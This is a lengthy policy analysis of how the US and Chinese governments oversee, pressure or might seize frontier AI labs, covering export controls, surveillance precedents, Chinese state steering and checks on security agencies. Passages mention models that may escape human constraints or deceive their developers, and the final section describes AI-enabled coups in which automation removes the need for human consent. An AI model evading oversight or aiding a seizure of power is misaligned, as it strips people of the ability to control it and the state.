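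Judges can also cancel an agency's action under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 if the action exceeds the agency's powers, skips a required step or lacks a reasoned explanation. Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found all of these faults in the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, and the government conceded the procedural errors. The act does not cover the president's own decisions.

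It also does not cover most export controls, because Congress exempted them in the 2018 law. A lab could still argue that Commerce had no authority at all or had violated the Constitution, but it could not win just by showing that officials had reasoned badly. This makes export controls attractive to an official who wants to avoid judges, as does the fact that they take effect at once, while a court needs time. In Anthropic's other case, Lin issued a first ruling 17 days after the company sued, almost as long as Lutnick's whole directive lasted.

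### Government shares and the draft bill

In early June, Trump expressed interest in the public owning stakes in the leading AI labs, according to The Cairo Review, which cites the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel as a precedent. The government got roughly 10% of Intel in August 2025, mostly by turning promised subsidies into shares. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board in most cases. In July 2025, the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which mines the rare-earth metals used in missile and aircraft parts.

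The government would have less to offer an AI lab, since no lab is waiting for billions in promised subsidies. It could pay cash, or help with chips, power and building permits. In return it would get a share of the profits, some votes, and perhaps early news of the company's plans. A 10% shareholder cannot stop a release or see the model weights unless the founders write those rights into the deal.

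Owning shares could make the government a more lenient overseer, because an official who blocked a launch would be reducing the value of a public investment. It would also complicate military purchasing, since the Pentagon would be choosing between a supplier the government partly owned and that supplier's competitors. The House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would set some limits on using the act to buy shares, so members of Congress have noticed the trend.

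Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill goes further, at least in its wording, and mentions "potential nationalization" for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Congress could give a president the statutory authority that Truman lacked. A takeover would then fall in the category where Justice Jackson considered presidential power strongest, and the main remaining obstacle would be compensation.

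Those words would not be enough to run a lab. An AI version of the Atomic Energy Act would have to cover the weights, the training code, rented data centres and the staff. Clauses on those subjects in a later draft would be much better evidence of a plan than the word "nationalization".

### Telephone surveillance, 2001 to 2015

In October 2001, three weeks after the 11 September attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept certain calls and emails between the United States and other countries without the court orders that a 1978 law generally required. The agency also collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. It depended on the telephone companies, which owned the cables and switches.

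From 1945 to 1975, American telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams, and Congress passed the 1978 law partly in response to that kind of spying. After the 2001 attacks, some telephone companies asked the NSA how they could help. The government told the companies in letters that the president had authorized the work and that it was lawful. Qwest, a smaller company, refused because it had seen no court order, and the programme went ahead without it.

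The New York Times revealed the interceptions in December 2005. Customers filed about 40 lawsuits, and the companies faced enormous claims. Their voluntary cooperation weakened their position, because they could not say that a court had forced them to help. In early 2007 the government placed the interceptions under the secret court that the 1978 law had created. When a judge there narrowed what the NSA could do, the administration turned to Congress.

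Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence and a former head of the NSA, led the campaign for a new law and warned publicly that the lawsuits could bankrupt the companies. Companies had helped voluntarily in 2001. In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary measure that let McConnell and the attorney general order companies to help watch people outside the country without individual warrants. When Yahoo resisted an order, the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost in court and had to comply.

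The Protect America Act shielded companies from liability only for future help. The FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 replaced it, kept the compulsory orders and added yearly court review of the rules for them. It also required judges to dismiss the lawsuits over past help if the attorney general certified that a company had acted on a written request describing the surveillance as authorized and lawful. A federal judge dismissed the cases in 2009.

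In this case informal help did lead to a law, which the security agencies pushed for. The surveillance continued after it was exposed, but the informal arrangement became too risky for the companies, which then had their own reasons to want a statute. The law gave the state authority over only one activity, though, and nobody proposed nationalizing AT&T. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden's leaks, Congress took back some of the power by ending the NSA's bulk collection of phone records and leaving the records with the companies.

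So far, AI labs feel less of this pressure than the telephone companies did. They need no immunity for letting the NSA test a model because no law forbids it, whereas the telephone companies had probably helped to break a law. Anthropic has called for a statute for a different reason, because it worries that officials can switch off its products without clear rules. Labs might want immunity like the telephone companies' if an unreleased model leaked from a government network and criminals used it to attack a hospital, because the victims would then sue the company that had volunteered the copy.

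## How China steers its AI companies without taking them over

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to support the state's intelligence work. This duty was already in place when DeepSeek, now one of the country's best-known AI developers, was founded in 2023. In the United States, by contrast, telephone companies helped the NSA for years before Congress passed a law covering that help. The Cairo Review calls the Chinese approach "state steering", in which officials use many separate powers to shape what private labs do without changing who owns them.

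### Who holds which power

| Channel | Who runs it | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Party organizations inside firms | The Communist Party | Contact with managers and staff |
| Model registration | The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator | Whether the public gets a model |
| Security and data reviews | The Cyberspace Administration, sometimes with the state security and police ministries | Data, foreign share listings, fines |
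| Small state shareholdings | Investment funds linked to the regulator | A board seat |
| Computing power | Planning and industry ministries, state-owned companies | Chips and data-centre capacity |
| Procurement | Civilian agencies and state companies; the armed forces for their own needs | Revenue and product design |
| Travel limits | The commerce ministry and others for formal bans; unnamed agencies for travel approvals | Whether key staff can leave the country |

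Most of these channels are civilian, though not independent of the party. The Cyberspace Administration, for example, is also the office of a party commission.

The Chinese Communist Party's constitution requires a party organization in any workplace with three or more full party members, and company law requires firms to provide what the organization needs to operate. In a private company, the organization does not normally run the business, but it gives officials a permanent contact inside. No public evidence shows how much influence these organizations have over research at DeepSeek or its rivals.

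Registration gives the state much firmer control. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot able to sway opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Under a 2024 technical guideline, companies are expected to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, many of them political, and to make sure the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. The NSA's benchmark covers only hacking. The Chinese rules apply only to public services, so a lab can train a model and use it internally without registering it.

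Some state funds also hold "golden shares", tiny stakes with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats. A fund linked to the internet regulator later took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. ByteDance and Alibaba both develop AI models, but these stakes are in businesses that distribute news and video, so they are better evidence of control over content than over model training.

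A security review can be much more disruptive. In 2021, officials from seven agencies, including the state security ministry, moved into the offices of the ride-hailing company DiDi, which had just sold shares in New York. DiDi later left the American exchange and was fined about $1.2 billion.

China treated AI labs more mildly in September 2026. Anthropic had accused seven Chinese labs of secretly forwarding their users' questions to Claude and training on the answers. The Cyberspace Administration summoned all seven, then focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot (Bai, *La Cina indaga su DeepSeek e Moonshot*, 2026). The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* (2026) reports that officials feared military and police information had reached the United States, so they interviewed executives at both companies. A civilian regulator was therefore protecting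 the armed forces' secrets. It had announced no penalties by late September.

Computing power may become the state's most important means of influencing AI companies. The Cairo Review notes that the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 provides for state purchases of computing services, computer leasing, and national monitoring and scheduling of capacity. With these tools, officials could slow a lab's next model without taking a stake in it. They can also influence which chips labs use. Trump has said that Beijing broadly refuses to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because it wants China to develop its own, according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*.

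### Travel approval for AI researchers

China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies. In May 2026, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private AI firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed approval to go abroad. Officials chose people for their importance to the country rather than their rank. Before the change, some engineers only had to report their trips, and in 2025 officials had merely advised leading AI figures to avoid the United States.

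InternetUA (2026), citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that by late September the spouses and children of certain executives also needed permission. All of this rests on anonymous sources. The reports do not name the agencies that grant approval, so it is unclear how much of the system the security services run.

The published rules are narrower. From 15 September, a new regulation let the commerce ministry and other ministries bar citizens from leaving the country if they had violated export or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Officials need not notify the person if doing so could affect national security, according to Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) stress that a person's job or employer alone is not enough for a ban, and note that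 an older exit law already gave the government a basis for restrictions.

The reported approvals therefore go further than the new regulation. They may rest on the older law, or engineers may not want to risk travelling without approval. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese trade-security centre, notes that in March, months before the regulation existed, officials reportedly barred the chief executive of the AI company Manus from leaving the country. Meta had agreed to buy Manus for $2 billion, and Beijing demanded that it undo the deal.

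Travel limits would keep a lab's researchers in the country after a takeover, but they can't make them work well. Ambitious engineers may also emigrate earlier in their careers, before they are important enough to have their travel restricted.

### Military-civil fusion and the mobilization law

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of using civilian technology, companies and infrastructure for military purposes, and of sharing military technology with civilian industry. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he became head of a party commission to direct it. The policy includes joint laboratories, shared technical standards, and contracts for private companies that once had little chance of selling to the armed forces. It makes cooperation easier, but not every technology company becomes a military contractor as a result.

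The revised National Defence Mobilization Law, in force since 1 October 2026, adds a plan for emergencies (Dangjian.cn, *National Defence Mobilization Law Takes Effect on 1 October 2026*, 2026). Ministries and provinces must prepare mobilization plans in peacetime, and the armed forces supply the military requirements. The government also surveys civilian resources, and anyone it surveys must answer truthfully and on time. Once the state orders mobilization, companies that supply technology, data or software to military producers must give those producers priority, which resembles a priority order under the American Defense Production Act.

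Normally the standing committee of the national legislature decides whether to mobilize. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, can act at once and report to the committee at the same time.

Officials may then requisition or expropriate civilian resources if reserves cannot meet the need in time, and may also impose controls on information networks, according to United Daily News' *China Revises the National Defence Mobilization Law* (2026). The newspaper's *NDRC Adds a National Defence Mobilization Department* (2026) reports that the military commission manages manpower and the civilian planning agency manages resources.

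Nobody outside the government knows whether a model's weights would count as a civilian resource. The law promotes mobilization forces in "emerging fields", but HK01's *Overhaul of the National Defence Mobilization Law* noted during the debate on the draft that officials had not said whether these fields included AI. If these fields do include AI, planners could use the surveys to legally collect the knowledge that American agencies now get mostly from volunteers.

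### What is known about DeepSeek, Alibaba and the armed forces

Chinese documents show that the armed forces use Chinese models. In October 2025, Reuters reported that about a dozen military tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco had also presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek.

These records do not show that DeepSeek helped. Its weights are public, so a military engineer can download a model and adapt it without contacting the company. In 2024, researchers, some of them from China's Academy of Military Science, described a military chatbot they had built on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. That did not show that Meta was working for the Chinese armed forces. A contract with DeepSeek, or company engineers at a military site, would be better evidence of a partnership.

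American officials make stronger claims. One told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations, but did not publish the evidence. The Cipher Brief reports that the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies in February 2026. But a company can qualify under the American law behind the list through research projects with China's industry ministry or by being in a military-civil fusion zone, even if it has never sold anything to the armed forces. The Cipher Brief also cites research from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, that connects DeepSeek with modernizing military health care, which is a military use but far removed from weapons.

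Bai reports that Anthropic also alleges that one person whose questions to Moonshot's Kimi chatbot reached Claude was probably linked to the Chinese armed forces. Even if Anthropic is right, one user of a public chatbot proves very little about Moonshot.

The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, and contrasts them with American labs that work openly with the Pentagon. That seems fair for direct involvement, although secrecy makes it hard to know. The contrast fits poorly with the idea that informal military ties lead to state control, because the Chinese state has more legal power over its labs even though American labs have better-documented military partnerships.

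### Whether Beijing would take over a lab

A state that can already compel AI companies to cooperate gains little from owning them and could lose a lot. The best Chinese labs need researchers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment, according to The Cairo Review, and a lab that answered to a ministry might lose all three. Chinese policy documents emphasize pay, support for private firms and access to computing, which suggests that officials understand this risk.

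Two earlier disputes show how the state treats private companies it distrusts. In November 2020, two days before shares in the financial technology company Ant Group were due to begin trading, regulators stopped the share sale. They made Ant restructure, and its founder, Jack Ma, later gave up control, but it remained a private company. Regulators went further with the insurer Anbang, taking it over in 2018 while prosecutors pursued its chairman for fraud. A state-managed fund put in about 60 billion yuan, and most of the business went to a new, state-controlled insurer.

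Beijing is therefore willing to take over a private firm whose failure could hurt millions of people. But an insurer keeps its policies and investments when its managers leave, whereas the most valuable people at an AI lab can resign. A travel ban keeps them from going abroad but doesn't stop them from resigning.

A crisis could persuade Chinese officials to take over AI companies. The Cairo Review lists several possible triggers: a war over Taiwan, a serious AI accident, a lab that becomes indispensable while defying the state, or leading labs' reliance on foreign computing or capital. Another is evidence that American labs have crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depends on firms whose interests differ from the state's. Even then, the Review predicts that officials would start with tighter licences, compulsory access and direct instructions.

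A US government takeover of an AI project would presumably alarm Beijing in the same way, since it would look like the start of a weapons project. But Beijing still wouldn't need to own its AI companies, because officials could use the mobilization law to make them put military work first while leaving their managers in place. Expropriation would make more sense if a company's managers refused or tried to move the lab abroad.

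### AI legislation and the Qiushi essay

China still has no single AI law. The government has regulated one problem at a time, and some of its main tools, including algorithm registration, rest on administrative rules rather than a statute. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation* recommends putting these tools into higher-level law when the time is right. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) describes an amendment that added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law and took effect on 1 January 2026.

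In May, the cabinet promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on AI. But its annual plan, as translated in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), has no AI law among the 14 drafts due to go to the legislature. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, said that new rules would cover a model's whole life cycle, including its data and computing power. According to Báo Mới's report on the planned standards, developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Officials could then learn about a model long before a company registers it for public use. Companies would also get transition periods and room for supervised trials, so the government does not seem to want to stop development.

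Two weeks later the party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an unusually grave essay, *How to Meet the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and might develop goals that threaten human survival. The essay never proposes taking over a company, although a party that believed this warning would have a powerful reason to control its labs. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and for international cooperation that begins with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief. A commentary on Qiushi's website had listed the same four domestic measures in July.

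### How each country reads the other

Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) is the most detailed Chinese reading of the June memorandum on AI in national security. It describes three phases, in which Trump first removed Biden's rules, then directed computing power and scientific data towards national goals, and finally let security agencies influence how companies deploy their models. The paper predicts that light regulation of industry will continue alongside strong intervention in security matters. It also notes disagreements within the US government, where Commerce worried about leaks of Anthropic's models while the NSA wanted to keep using them.

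Chinese writers do not all think the American labs have become state projects. Zhou Li (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, sees the US government tightening its control and says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has pressed leading AI firms to discuss placing about 5% of their shares in a government-chosen vehicle. But Zhong Yan (2026), in *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?*, the July commentary on Qiushi's website, complains that Washington leaves too much to the market and pays too little attention to safety.

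Americans have a simplified picture of China too. The Cipher Brief claims that Beijing can put its technology sector to work for the military "tomorrow", while Washington must pass a bill first. This claim overlooks the researchers China could lose and the powers American presidents already have. It also helps the case of anyone who wants Washington to move faster.

The Fudan paper predicts that other major countries will adjust their policies in response to the American ones, but it names no Chinese measure adopted for that reason. Several candidates can be ruled out because they predate the American policies.

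| Chinese step | Date in 2026 | Was it a response to the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilization law | First reading 27 April | Not to the 5 June memorandum; the reform began in 2019 |
| Plan for AI legislation | 11 May | Not to the memorandum, which came later |
| Travel approvals | Reported in May | Not to the memorandum; officials feared technology leaks |
| Investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot | September | Yes, to accusations by Anthropic |
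| Life-cycle rules for AI | Announced 3 November | Possibly, but no public evidence connects them |

People's Daily Online's *Draft revision to China's National Defense Mobilization Law submitted for first reading* (2026) confirms the first date. The September investigation was a reaction to a company's report about data, not to American control of AI labs.

Examples of the United States reacting to China are easier to find. In the June memorandum, Trump offered American labs protection against distillation, and in September the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of it, which China's foreign ministry rejected. American agencies therefore began working more closely with American labs partly because of alleged distillation by Chinese companies. Neither government has yet been shown to have tightened control of its labs because the other did, although analysts in both countries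 expect this to happen.

### Which comes first, the law or the request

China's travel limits followed its usual order, with broad powers first and detailed rules last. An exit law that took effect in 2013 gave officials broad power to stop people from leaving the country. Advice to avoid the United States came in 2025, followed by required approvals and then a regulation with more specific grounds for stopping travel. Because of the 2013 law, an AI founder who got a friendly warning in 2025 already knew that the state could stop the next trip.

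In the United States, agencies have more often started by getting access to companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in 2024, nearly two years before Trump signed an order on early access, and that order left participation voluntary. Some legal powers did come first. The Defense Production Act is older than any AI lab, and the Biden administration required companies to submit reports before most of the current arrangements existed. But American officials had to stretch export law to restrict Fable 5, and they are still unsure how a court would rule.

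The Cairo Review expects the two systems to fail in different ways. Chinese officials may gradually steer companies so heavily that they drive away talent, while American officials may wait for a crisis and then improvise. A Chinese founder who receives a government request can also assume that officials have the power to insist, whereas Anthropic could doubt that the Pentagon had that power and sued it six days after Hegseth signed the designation.

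## Who can check these agencies, and whether their early role is desirable

Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because Hegseth had signed a formal designation. When a lab lets the NSA test a model, or delays a launch after a phone call, nobody signs an order that a judge could cancel. Several bodies supervise the security agencies, but they mostly review budgets, searches and formal decisions, and a friendly agreement between an agency and a company may involve none of these.

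### What each check can see and stop

| Check | What it can see | What it can stop before a formal order exists |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Classified briefings on intelligence activities | Little, unless Congress cuts money or passes a law |
| Armed services committees | Pentagon budgets, reports and large contracts | A programme that needs new money |
| Inspectors general | An agency's files and staff | Nothing directly, but they can report to Congress |
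| Courts | The evidence the two sides submit | Very little, until someone can show harm and is willing to sue |
| Public records law | Agency documents, minus secrets and business information | Nothing |
| The press | Whatever insiders reveal | Nothing directly, but officials may back down |

By law, the intelligence agencies must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their intelligence activities. That plainly includes an NSA operation against a Chinese lab, but it may not include testing an American company's model or helping the company vet its engineers. Members who object to what they learn also can't discuss it in public. In July 2003, after a briefing on the NSA's warrantless interceptions, Senator Jay Rockefeller complained in a handwritten letter to Vice President Cheney that he could not consult his staff or a lawyer, but the interceptions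 continued.

The armed services committees have more influence because they work through the annual defence act, which Congress used to demand a report from the Pentagon's steering committee on advanced AI. But when the Pentagon signed its four AI agreements in mid-2025, it had to notify Congress in advance only of prototype deals above $500 million, and all four were well below that. If a lab offers early access for free, that access doesn't appear in the budget.

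Inspectors general investigate the agencies from inside. They can read classified files and question staff, but they can't stop a programme. Five of them published a joint report on the surveillance programme set up after the September 11 attacks, but only in 2009, nearly eight years after it began, and only because Congress had ordered it. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

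Courts can review an agency's work with a lab only if someone injured by it sues. A lab that cooperates has no wish to sue, and outsiders struggle to show that the cooperation has injured them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their own calls. Anthropic won its injunction, but only after officials had openly punished it.

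The Freedom of Information Act covers agencies but not companies. Officials can withhold classified material, trade secrets and internal advice, and a 1959 law lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities. The act did make the Pentagon's AI contracts public, but only after a lawsuit.

Journalists have revealed more about the 2026 arrangements than any official body, mostly through anonymous sources. But journalists depend on sources being willing to talk and editors being willing to publish. The New York Times, for example, held its story about the NSA's interceptions for more than a year at the White House's request.

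Glennon (2014), in *Double Government*, argued that a network of security officials really makes national security policy. He called judicial review of it "negligible" and congressional oversight "dysfunctional". Judge Lin's August ruling for Anthropic is hard to reconcile with his claim about judicial review, although the D.C. Circuit's September ruling for the Pentagon fits it well. Glennon's description is most accurate for arrangements that never reach a court.

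### Michaels on handshake agreements

Jon Michaels, a law professor at UCLA, explained in a 2008 article, *All the President's Spies*, why agencies and companies prefer informal arrangements. After the September 11 attacks, the agencies wanted data held by private companies. A formal request could require a warrant or a subpoena, which leaves a record and may involve a judge, while an informal request required only an executive's agreement. Executives agreed out of patriotism, or because they hoped for contracts and friendlier regulators.

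In one of his examples, FedEx gave officials access to part of its customer database and set up its own small police force, which got a seat on a regional terrorism task force. None of this required Congress to pass a law.

In Michaels's account, informal partnerships between agencies and companies remove several checks at once. Judges and committees never receive the paperwork that would alert them, a company that might have insisted on a warrant doesn't ask for one, and customers can't complain because they never learn what happened. He wanted Congress and the inspectors general to receive reports on these partnerships, and he wanted to give companies reasons to insist on formal legal process.

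Agencies sometimes choose informality for reasons other than avoiding the law, though the effect on oversight is much the same. *The evolution of public-private intelligence 'partnerships' during the Global War on Terrorism* attributes the growth of these partnerships partly to a political climate after the Cold War that favoured privatization and partly to changing threats.

Michaels's analysis closely fits the 2026 testing arrangements, which are in one respect even harder to check. The telephone companies had exposed their customers' calls, which gave insiders a reason to leak and customers a reason to sue. An NSA test of a model does not expose anyone's messages, and if the agency misuses what it learns, the victims may be foreign hospitals or future voters who do not know the test took place.

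### The end of public reports

For a while, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, published assessments of how capable and safe certain models were. In June 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing them while they put Trump's order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They had already told it to take down its announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

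AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, was still publishing nothing in November. In August, members of Congress had begun asking why. The centre had no permanent director, and its $10 million annual budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told AP that the centre's staff were now reporting informally to a White House office.

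That reporting line illustrates the problem Michaels described. A congressional committee can easily summon the commerce secretary, but presidents of both parties have resisted letting their White House advisers testify. If an adviser asked the centre to soften a finding, the committee might never know. There is no evidence that any adviser has done so. Some people think working closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

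The rules for the government's own use of AI have also become less detailed. Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11, replaced a Biden memorandum that came with a framework banning some uses and requiring extra scrutiny of others. EPIC points out that NSPM-11 has no equivalent. Klare (2026) notes in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that it does forbid "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but banning unlawful surveillance adds no new legal limit. An inspector general can check an agency against a specific list of banned uses much more easily than against a promise to obey the law.

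### What the companies can do

In *Secrecy Surrogates*, Deeks (2020) accepts that committees, courts and leakers are weak checks on secret government, and looks for other bodies that could help, including technology companies. Rozenshtein made a related argument in an earlier article, *Surveillance Intermediaries*. Google, Apple and Facebook can limit surveillance, he argued, because the government needs their cooperation and they can insist on legal process, go to court or change their products.

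AI labs also benefit from how quickly their products go out of date. An agency that wants next year's model has to stay on reasonable terms with the company that will make it. Although Anthropic could not alter a copy of Claude on the Pentagon's network, the Pentagon could get its successor only from Anthropic. An agency using an old model to find software flaws would gradually fall behind criminals using a new one.

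The labs can also benefit from disagreements among officials. The NSA wanted to keep using Anthropic's Mythos while the Pentagon was trying to drop the company. As Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gained influence over model testing, OpenAI talked to officials about preserving CAISI's role, Hindustan Times reported. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the June order assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing.

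Publicity is useful only if the company is allowed to speak. Anthropic published its objections to the Fable order, and Amodei announced his refusal of Hegseth's terms before the deadline. Yahoo fought a surveillance order in 2007 and 2008 but could not tell its users about the case for years. A lab that signs a classified agreement could face a similar restriction.

Nobody chose these companies to protect the public from its government. *Developments in the Law* (2018), in the Harvard Law Review, makes this point about surveillance, where technology companies happened to hold everyone's data. A lab will resist an agency when resistance suits its leaders, staff or customers. OpenAI and Google accepted terms that Anthropic refused, so the protection extended only as far as Anthropic's own policy.

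### Employee protests and their results

Employees sometimes resist when their leaders don't. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire. Maven continued with other suppliers, including Palantir.

Other protests achieved less. In 2019 Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel a $480 million contract to supply headsets to the Army, and chief executive Satya Nadella refused. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with Israel. In February 2026 hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to hold to the same limits as Anthropic. Both companies still agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for all lawful purposes.

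Maven was a small contract for Google, and the company feared losing engineers it could not easily replace. By 2026 the business was larger, and a company that refused it risked punishment. Protests also seem to move the work to another company more often than they stop it.

AP reports that Trump made a series of policy changes after a little-known Anthropic engineer quit and warned publicly about the dangers of AI development. The engineer may have influenced those changes, but alarming incidents with AI agents had also been in the news for weeks, so it is hard to judge how much.

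AI lab staff showed their power most clearly in a company dispute. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days. The threat was believable because Microsoft had the money and computers to let them continue their work. Engineers at a lab taken over by the government could likewise threaten to join other labs, unless the government had taken over those too.

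### Why a seized lab might not produce the next model

Officials could copy a lab's weights, training code and data, but jhallard argues that much of the other knowledge a lab needs exists only in people's heads, such as which experiment to trust, why a training run went wrong, and who can fix it. These researchers can't easily replace one another, and California's ban on non-compete agreements lets them change employers at will. Meta offered some researchers packages worth tens of millions of dollars but still had not caught up with the leading American labs when jhallard was writing in 2026.

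A seizure could also interrupt several processes that help a lab stay ahead. People using a model produce data for training the next one. Revenue and investment pay for larger clusters. Good coding models help engineers build better models, so a lab that falls a few weeks behind in coding tools may fall further behind in everything else. An administration that took a lab out of the commercial market to work on secret projects would lose most of the user data and the revenue.

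A project could suffer even if no staff resigned. In jhallard's scenario, engineers stop working late, write more memos to protect themselves, and take twice as long to deliver what the Pentagon asked for. An outside manager would have trouble telling the slowdown from an ordinary technical delay.

This is an insider's judgement, not a finding, and Meta's experience shows only that money can't quickly buy a leading team. Coerced engineers have sometimes done first-rate work. Andrei Tupolev designed the Tu-2, one of the best Soviet bombers of the Second World War, while a prisoner of the secret police. But an American president could not imprison a lab's researchers, and they have had good job offers elsewhere.

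The researchers' leverage is also shrinking. AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs. jhallard contrasts a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one run by 15 executives who oversee automated research. Governments can pressure executives by removing them, investigating them or offering them contracts. A government could therefore wait until a lab no longer needed the staff who might walk out, by which time its models would also be more dangerous to misuse.

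### The case for early involvement

Security is the easiest part of the case to accept. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described 38 ways to steal a model's weights and five levels of protection. They thought no lab could yet reach the highest level, which would stop the most capable states, and that a lab would probably need government help to reach it.

But the security agencies have lost dangerous software of their own. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. North Korean hackers used one of them in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted hospitals across Britain. Every extra copy of a model's weights gives thieves another target. The threat of theft is therefore a much better argument for advice, vetting and mock attacks than for giving an agency its own copy.

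Early involvement might also prevent a repeat of June's confusion over Fable. Officials who already know a lab's staff and safeguards can ask for a narrow fix where they might otherwise have to shut the whole product down. But Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times, and officials still improvised when Amazon called. Early access helps only if someone has decided beforehand what counts as an emergency and who will handle reports of one. Such plans also make mistaken interventions easier, so it matters who may start the plans and who can end them.

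The third argument is democratic. A few executives decide how quickly to develop a technology that could harm everyone. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that when some of them asked for a slowdown, David Sacks told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He was probably right that they could slow down alone, but people who think the public should have a say worry that executives can make that decision by themselves. Clayton's reasoning is more practical. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* quotes him as saying that when something is both an opportunity and a threat, "you better get your arms around it".

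Elected officials have a better claim than executives to set public limits. But an intelligence agency acting in secret is a poor substitute for a legislature, because voters can't reward or punish officials for decisions they never hear about. The democratic argument supports a statute and a regulator who answers to Congress, and it supports the NSA's current role only as a temporary measure.

### The case against it

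Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told AP that appointing Clayton and Emil Michael treats model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into power stations would help criminals. But the government could disclose that it had tested a model, how long it kept the model and whether it asked for changes, without revealing any method of attack.

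The agencies also lack expertise in much of AI safety. The NSA has deep expertise in hacking and the nuclear laboratories in weapons, but neither specializes in detecting whether a model deceives its developers or pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Hindustan Times noted that the June memorandum's section on AI threats assigns tasks to security officials and omits CAISI.

Nobody outside the agencies has mastered AI testing either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are often a poor guide to a model's behaviour outside the test. But civilian scientists can publish their methods and let others find the mistakes, while a classified benchmark gets much less of that criticism.

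Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, is more concerned about an arms race. He argues that treating AI as a security matter steers it towards institutions with security clearances, where military projects get most of the money and attention. Medicine and education get less than they might have. In his account, other countries see this and do the same, so cooperation shrinks and each government ends up with the rivalry it feared.

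So far there is little evidence of this spiral between the United States and China, and labs were already racing one another before the agencies took much interest. Security agencies can also help end a race. In the 1970s, American and Soviet leaders could accept limits on missiles partly because their spy satellites let them count each other's missiles. A government that knows nothing about its own labs could hardly assure another country that they had slowed down.

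### AI-enabled coups

In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought published the most detailed argument about AI and seizures of power. It begins with the fact that ordinary coups need many people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, and any of them may refuse. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, the KGB's own special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed.

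Some invented numbers show why this matters. If a plot needs 100 people to go along, and each does so with a probability of 95%, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If it needs only five, the chance is 0.95^5, or about 77%. (Real conspirators influence one another, so the true figures would differ.)

Second, AI could do the work of most of those people. *Gradual Disempowerment (2025)* similarly argues that soldiers and police restrain a government because they can refuse its orders, and that automation weakens this restraint. Once machines handle weapons, surveillance and paperwork, a leader needs far less human consent, and control depends on whom the machines obey.

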